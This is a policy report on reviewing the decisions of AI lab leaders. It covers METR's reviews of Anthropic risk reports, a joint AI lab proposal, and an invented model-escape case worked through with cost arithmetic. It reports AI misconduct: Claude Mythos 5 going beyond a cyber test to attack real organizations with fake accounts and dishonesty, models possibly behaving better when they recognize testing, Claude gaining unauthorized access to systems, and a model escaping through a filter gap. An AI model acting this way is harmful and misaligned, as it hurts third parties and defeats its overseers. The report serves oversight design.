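### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models and studies their risks, has carried out the most detailed outside reviews of AI companies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. The companies could not block publication of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

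Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous its own models are, and METR reviews parts of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR had seen some unpublished material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the danger that models might pursue aims their developers never intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for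 confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's check. That is reassuring about this review, but the right is still a serious weakness, because the public might never learn about a review that the company vetoed.

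METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers where they rested on redacted evidence, so readers can see how much they are taking on trust, although they cannot check the reasoning.

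The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), comes closest to judging a leader's decision. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold is much like deciding whether an outbreak is an international health emergency. But METR did not assess whoever made that decision or ask whether a careful executive with the same evidence would have decided differently.

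Anthropic also sets its own risk thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good technical reasons for the change. At WHO, however, member states define an emergency, and a Director-General cannot alter the definition.

### Two reports on one incident

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The model had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI made the incident public on 4 August, and on 23 October it and Anthropic published separate studies of what had gone wrong.

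The UK AISI studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project and what this implied for human oversight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) draws on the records of the nine runs and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic might have trained them better, or they might have recognized that they were being tested.

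Publishing two reports was useful because it exposed that disagreement, which a joint report might have played down. But neither organization was a neutral judge. Anthropic had built the model, and AISI had run the test with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic notes that this was AISI's normal practice at the time, and AISI has since ended it. Someone at AISI had accepted the risk of testing an aggressive model on the open internet, and no outside panel has published a judgement on whether that was reasonable.

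### Whether anyone judged a leader

| Review | Who ordered it | Evidence available | What the public received | What it judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale, 2024 | A committee of OpenAI's board | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | OpenAI's summary | Altman's conduct and the old board's decision to dismiss him |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic, which engaged METR | Anthropic's internal risk report | The full review | The argument in one section of the report |
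| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic, which gave METR access | The private risk report and extensive internal data | The conclusions, without much of the evidence | The argument in another section, and how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| AISI, October 2026 | AISI | Records of its own test | Its report | The model's behaviour and lessons for oversight |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic | Records of the nine runs | Its report | The model's behaviour |

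Only WilmerHale's review judged a leader, and it did not examine how he had handled a dangerous model. The other reviews sometimes criticize management indirectly, since a company's executives are responsible for weak monitoring, but none identifies who made a particular decision.

AI executives sometimes answer for their conduct in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had complained about, among other things, a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents involving Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later backed away from that letter. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and took responsibility. In Bovens's terms, he gave an account, but Calvin could not demand documents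 or impose consequences.

Calvin also criticized Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point that a rigid rule may force a bad decision in a situation nobody foresaw when writing it. But a reviewer needs to know which rule applied at the time, and it is much easier to tell whether a chief executive broke a firm commitment than whether he used his flexibility badly.

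### Proposals for a joint AI lab

Supporters of a joint lab have focused mostly on who would own it and how it would stay secure, and less on its director. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, because its members would ban such work everywhere else. Governments would then have no rival lab to compare the director's conduct with, and no other lab to turn to if the director made a serious mistake.

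Others propose a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals range from a shared research centre to a lab that would compete with the leading companies. A version that closely copied CERN's constitution would have a stronger check on its director than WHO has, since CERN's member states can dismiss their Director-General by a two-thirds majority. But CERN offers little guidance on emergency powers, because its Director-General does not run anything that could endanger the public on the scale that the proposals' supporters fear from advanced AI.

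The research organization Forethought has suggested an "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat was an international body, founded in 1964, that built the first global network of communications satellites. It gave members votes in proportion to their investment, an arrangement that could let the United States lead an AI project while its partners had a real share in it. But in Intelsat's early years an American company, Comsat, both managed the network and held more than half the votes on the committee that supervised it. If a state with that many votes supported the director of a joint AI lab, even a damning review might have no consequences.

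### The bills before the US Congress

Three major proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December.

The three proposals differ in how early the government would step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

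Anthropic had circulated a draft bill of its own, which leaked in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no law, because it would override so much state legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

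These proposals deal with models and companies. A regulator could use them to stop a dangerous release without asking whether the chief executive should have acted a week earlier. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would come closest to making such a review possible, because they could be present when executives made decisions and could describe what happened to a later inquiry.

### How an AI lab differs from WHO

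WHO's panels signed confidentiality agreements but still published most of their reasoning. An AI lab has stronger reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how it speeds up its research could help a less careful competitor. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the management. A joint lab run by several states would also have military secrets, because a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks can also be used as a weapon, and the member states might refuse to share some of the evidence even with one another.

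Few outsiders have the skills to review an AI lab, and most of those who do depend on the companies for access. AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An evaluator that criticizes a company too sharply could lose its access. METR received more access to Anthropic after its critical review of the February report, but one example offers limited reassurance when companies can still refuse access.

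A lab's machine records are far more complete than any records WHO has, because AI systems leave transcripts of what they did, often step by step. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material for METR, it discovered that the scan had left out some relevant transcripts, and so found the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

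No human panel could read so much, so a reviewer would have to use AI to search the records, possibly a model from the company under review. The episode also suggests that outside scrutiny can turn up evidence even before the outsiders have read anything. But transcripts record what a model did, not why a chief executive let it continue, so a panel would still need decision logs, messages and interviews.

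The greatest difference is that the chief of an AI lab can order staff to switch a model off, while a WHO Director-General can only advise governments, many of which ignored the alarm over COVID-19. Switching the model off ends the danger from it unless it has already spread beyond the lab's computers, so reviewers would find it easier to estimate how much harm a delay had caused. In the test that compares false alarms with missed emergencies, a needless shutdown mainly loses the lab time and money, while a late one could harm people everywhere, so a chief who thinks mostly of the lab's interests will tend to wait too long.

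Unlike a Director-General responding to an epidemic, the head of an AI lab is responsible for starting the training run that later has to be stopped, so a review also has to cover a longer period. Even if the head stopped the run within minutes, reviewers would need to ask whether the evidence had justified starting it.

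## A review procedure for the director of a joint AI lab

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. None specified who may authorize a restart or what evidence that person needs.

The founding treaty of a joint lab could settle both questions and specify in advance how outsiders will judge the director's emergency decisions. The procedure below is this report's proposal, and no government or lab has adopted it. It assumes that several states own the lab, that a council of their representatives governs it, and that the director may halt training or cut off users in an emergency without asking the council first.

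### What starts a review

A review would begin automatically whenever the director halted training for more than 24 hours or cut off a member state. The director could not choose its timing, and governments could not bargain over its mandate. Canada's inquiry law works this way, whereas the UN's Rwanda inquiry began only after someone proposed it.

Shorter halts would be too common for a full panel to review each one. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, staff may stop runs over alerts that prove trivial. The review staff would instead check a random sample of short halts each year, which might also expose a director who ended every halt after 23 hours to avoid a panel review.

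If only the use of emergency powers led to a review, directors would have a reason not to use them. A review would therefore also begin if staff could not rule out a dangerous breach and the director decided against a halt. Aviation has a comparable rule in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards for crash investigations. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), requires states to investigate serious incidents as well as accidents, except those involving the lightest aircraft, because the difference between the two "lies only in the result".

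Fear of a review could still make a director timid, as attacks on WHO over H1N1 may have made its leaders before Ebola. Reviewing inaction as well as action would help, as would requiring the panel to endorse sound decisions that turned out to be needless. These measures would only partly solve the problem, because governments and newspapers would blame a director for an expensive false alarm months before any panel reported.

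### Checks that cannot wait for the report

The harm may be irreversible before a review panel meets. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government might run a single national project. She argues that losing control of AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. If a director let a dangerous run continue and the model escaped, a report seven months later would not bring it back. At best, the prospect of a review would make the director more careful.

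The lab therefore needs other controls that work sooner and do not depend on a review. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three such controls: letting technical staff as well as leaders trigger a pause, requiring a safety case before each new stage of the project, and giving a board of technical experts legal power to block new training.

The council also needs a quick way to correct the director. Perez argues that an order to stop should give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless someone shows again that it is necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, sets no expiry date for orders, but it would let a company ask the government to reconsider one within 48 hours. The government would have to answer within five days, and the order would stay in force in the meantime.

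The lab could combine these ideas for cuts in access. A state that lost access could appeal to the council within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days of the appeal. The cut would end after 14 days unless the council renewed it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on treaties to restrict AI development, cautions that fixed expiry dates give interested parties an obvious moment to lobby. Members would lobby before day 14, but without an expiry date the director could exclude a state indefinitely.

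Letting a halt in training expire automatically would be dangerous, because if the council deadlocked, the run would restart without anyone having made it safe. During the first 14 days of a halt, the director could restart training once outside evaluators had accepted a written safety case. After that, the council would also have to agree to the restart.

All member states should hear of an emergency decision within an hour, which is realistic even for secret information. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US government system for urgent cables, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

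### The decision log and access to secret files

The director would have to log every emergency decision. A two-minute voice recording would be enough at the time, but a written entry would have to follow within 24 hours. The entry would give the evidence, the options the director rejected, the advice of staff (including those who disagreed), rough estimates of the probabilities and costs, and what would make the director reverse the decision. A copy would go immediately to the review staff, outside the lab, so that nobody could make the record look better after learning how the crisis ended. The UN had no such record of why Boutros-Ghali chose the bank for the Oil-for-Food programme, and the IMF's evaluators sometimes could not find out who had made a decision.

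Directors who know a panel will read the log will write it with the panel in mind, so reviewers would also need emails and machine records to compare it with. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry, the automatic record of its activity. The lab should secure both as part of the halt. Perez notes that cutting the power may destroy logs investigators need. He also lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself to the electricity supply. Instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect elsewhere. The log should therefore state exactly what the director stopped.

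Annex 13 entitles crash investigators to "unrestricted access to all available evidential material without delay". A joint lab could promise the same access only to people with security clearance, which can take months to obtain. Possible reviewers would therefore get clearance before any emergency and read the most sensitive files at the lab. A member state might still refuse to show them its own intelligence, such as a tip that prompted the director to act. The panel could not force the state to hand it over, but it would report the refusal and would not base a finding on evidence it had not seen.

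Publishing the review carries a separate risk, because an account of how a model escaped might help someone repeat it. The panel would write a full report for the council and a shorter one for the public. It would consult the lab's security officers, then decide for itself what to remove. The public version would contain every verdict and mark each removal, much like METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Readers would sometimes have to take the most important facts on trust. The procedure cannot stop a member government from leaking the full report.

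### Reviewers the director does not choose

The council would elect a standing list of 30 people by a two-thirds majority, each for a single six-year term. The list would include AI researchers, security specialists, judges and people who have managed other kinds of emergency. No one could join if they had worked for the lab or taken its money in the previous five years. The review staff would draw five names by lot within a week of a review starting. The draw would exclude citizens of the director's own country and of any state the director had cut off. It would also exclude anyone who had advised on the decision, as Mackenzie had before he joined the H1N1 review.

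Aviation is also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. In March 2026 ICAO approved guidance, applicable only from 23 November 2028, under which a state with a conflict may hand an investigation to another state or invite outside observers. A joint lab could invite observers from countries that do not own it, which would be particularly useful if the members were protecting one another.

The panel would need permanent staff with a budget that neither the director nor an annual council vote could cut. It would then rely less on the lab than the Ebola Panel did on WHO, but reviewers would still depend on the lab for expertise, which is the more basic problem.

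Perez points out that AI developers design the tests of their own models, interpret the results and influence what outsiders may examine. Airlines have engineers and flight data they can use to challenge an aircraft manufacturer, but organizations that use AI systems cannot inspect the models. If the joint lab were the only place allowed to build advanced AI, almost everyone who understood its models would have worked there recently, and the five-year rule would exclude them.

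Former employees could advise the panel without voting, and national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could lend it evaluators. If reviewers used the lab's own AI to search its records, they could test the search by hiding a few known incidents in the records and checking whether it found them all. These measures would catch some errors, but the panel would still rely on the lab to explain much of what its newest model could do.

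### Deadlines borrowed from aviation

Annex 13 is a good source of deadlines because investigators in many countries already work to them. The current edition took effect on 28 November 2024, and *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the same main time limits. In the proposed version, day 0 is the day the director first uses an emergency power.

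| Step | Annex 13 | Joint AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Immediately | Day 0, with a panel by day 7 |
| First report of the facts | Within 30 days | Day 30 |
| Draft sent out for comment | No fixed date | Day 120 |
| Time for comments | 30 days, or 60 on request | The same |
| Final report | Within 12 months, if possible | Day 210 |
| Vote by the governing body | None | Day 240 |
| Reply to recommendations | Within 90 days | Within 90 days, by day 300 |

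The first report would contain only established facts. In aviation, the investigating state may keep its first report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although Annex 13 recommends publishing one for accidents that attract great public attention. The lab's panel would publish whatever it safely could. Like crash investigators, it would also issue urgent safety recommendations at any stage of the review.

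Seven months is a tight deadline for the final report, but a lab already has its machine records, whereas crash investigators may have to recover wreckage from the sea. A report that took a year might also concern a model the lab had since replaced.

Aviation investigators often miss their deadline. IATA, the airlines' association, found that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had a published final report, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* describes some progress. The words "if possible" in the deadline give slow investigators an excuse. Governments have been slow to tighten the rules, and ICAO, which recommended publishing final reports in 1979, made it a standard only in 1994. The founders of a lab could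 omit "if possible" from the start. If the report were late, the panel would explain publicly who or what had delayed it, and the council would vote on day 240 using the evidence it had.

### Separate findings

The panel would report separately on the director, the member states and the rules. The Carlsson inquiry made similar distinctions in its report on Rwanda, whereas the Ebola Panel left readers unsure whether Chan had made bad decisions.

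The panel would give each of the director's decisions one of three verdicts: sound, open to reasonable disagreement, or unsound. It would judge each decision on what the director knew or could easily have found out on the day it was made. The director would see any criticism in the draft and could reply, as witnesses could in the Volcker inquiry.

This departs from aviation's rules, which bar investigators from assigning blame or disclosing the names of the people involved. The lab's engineers and junior staff would keep both protections, but the director would not.

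### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. Ten states own the lab, and their research institutes use its best model remotely. The trouble begins much as it did at OpenAI in September 2026, when IANS reported that a model got out through a gap in the filter meant to block internet addresses.

| Day | What the director knows | What the director does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (4 March 2030) | A model in training seems to have reached an outside server. Staff cannot rule out an escape within 30 minutes and put the chance at 10%. | Halts all training |
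| 2 (6 March) | The traffic passed through 14 accounts in member states A and B. Staff put the chance that someone is stealing the model at 10%. They advise suspending the 14 accounts and making all other users in both states renew their passwords. | Cuts off all 2,300 users in A and B |
| 5 (9 March) | A and B, which appealed on day 3, show that 11 of the accounts belong to an approved project. Staff lower the chance of theft to 3%. | Keeps both measures |
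| 7 (11 March) | The council rejects the appeal by six votes to four. | Keeps both measures |
| 9 (13 March) | Engineers close the gap in the filter but still cannot explain the traffic. | Orders tests |
| 12 (16 March) | The tests find no other gap, and outside evaluators accept the safety case. | Restores training and all access |

#### The halt

A halt costs the lab $20 million a day, and on day 0 the staff expect to need three days to find out whether the model has escaped, so a needless halt should cost $60 million. If the escape is real, three more days of training would add an estimated $3 billion of harm. By the cost test, the director should halt if the chance of a real escape exceeds 60/(60 + 3,000), or about 2%. The staff estimate a 10% chance. At that probability, the expected harm is $54 million from halting and $300 million from continuing.

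The panel would then ask how wrong the figures would have to be to reverse the answer. At a 10% chance, continuing would have been better only if the extra harm from a real escape were below $540 million, which is less than a fifth of the estimate, so the halt was sound.

The halt lasted 12 days and cost $240 million. The panel should not hold that against the original decision, because the director had good reason to expect three days. Even at that cost, the threshold would have been only 7.4%. Keeping the halt in place was a separate decision and was also reasonable, because the gap stayed open until day 9 and a new run might have used it.

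#### The access cut

The director could defend the cut with the same kind of arithmetic. Cutting off both states costs $100 million if nobody is stealing the model, and prevents $2 billion of harm if somebody is. On these figures, the cut is justified if the chance of theft is above 100/(100 + 2,000), or about 5%. The staff had put the chance at 10%.

This comparison leaves out the staff's recommendation to suspend 14 accounts and renew the other passwords. That would have cost $10 million and, by their estimate, removed 98% of the danger. Cutting off everyone cost an extra $90 million if the suspicion was false, and prevented only another $40 million of harm if it was true. The extra step was worth taking only if the chance of theft exceeded 90/(90 + 40), or 69%.

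The cut was unsound. It would have been justified only if a theft would do about 20 times as much harm as the staff's estimate of $2 billion. Someone who feared that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe might well believe that, but the director used the same $2 billion figure in the log. The case for the cut weakened further on day 5, when the estimated chance of theft fell to 3%.

The director might object that a warning to A and B could have alerted a thief. That would justify withholding the reasons from the two governments for a few hours, but it would not explain why the log listed only "security" as the reason for the cut, or why the director rejected a measure that staff could have applied without warning anyone.

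In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Perez explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so, lacking a narrower option, it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them fully until 1 July. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but without stated reasons outsiders could not tell whether the order was proportionate.

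#### If the alarm was false

Suppose that in May the panel's technical staff find either that the model had been sending parts of itself to an outside server through one of the 14 accounts, or that the monitoring software had mislabelled a harmless backup. In both cases the panel should conclude that the halt was sound and the access cut was unsound, because the evidence the director had on 4 and 6 March would be the same.

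People would find this hard to accept. Critics would say that the director had wasted $240 million if the alarm proved false, and supporters would say that events had justified the cut if it proved real. The hardest case would be one where the model had used a fifteenth account in state A that nobody suspected and that a new password would not have secured. The full cut would have stopped this, and the staff's plan would not have. The cut would still have been unsound, because the director was lucky and had no evidence of another account.

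To limit outcome bias, the five reviewers would record provisional verdicts before the technical staff told them what had caused the alarm. This would work only if the press had not already reported the cause. Reviewers who later changed a verdict would have to explain why.

The outcome should still affect the repairs, and perhaps any compensation for A and B. It should change a verdict only if it reveals something about what the director could have known. If, for example, the director had opened an email on 4 March that listed the backup, the panel would have to reconsider its verdict on the halt. Annex 13 similarly requires a state to reopen a closed investigation when significant new evidence appears.

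#### The council's vote

The panel would publish its final report on 30 September 2030. Besides giving its verdicts on the director, it would find that six member states had upheld the cutoff without asking for the staff's advice. It would also criticize the rules for letting the director cut off a whole state when suspending a few accounts would be enough.

On 30 October the council would vote on whether to accept the findings on the director and how to respond. It could take no action, reprimand the director, narrow the emergency powers or begin dismissal proceedings. Dismissal would require a verdict of "unsound", a two-thirds majority and then, to satisfy the Bustani judgment, a separate hearing. In this case, a reprimand and a narrower power to cut access would be reasonable, because the director made one good decision and one bad one in three days, and there is no sign in the log that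 the director meant to harm A or B.

Those two states might still use the vote to retaliate for past disputes. They would need five more votes to begin dismissal proceedings, and could not begin them at all over a decision that the panel had called sound. But the procedure does not solve this problem either, because governments could punish a director by withholding money or refusing a second term, whatever the panel found, and could also protect a bad one. Each state should therefore have one vote on the director's conduct and give its reasons publicly, although a country that paid for most of the lab might refuse to join on those terms.

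By 29 December, everyone who received a recommendation would have to accept or refuse it, with reasons, in a public register. Each entry would name the official responsible and a completion date, and only the review staff could mark it as complete. The staff would test whether the lab could suspend individual accounts rather than accept a new policy document as proof. They would choose a few accounts without warning, ask the lab to suspend them, and check that everyone else in the account holders' countries could still log in.
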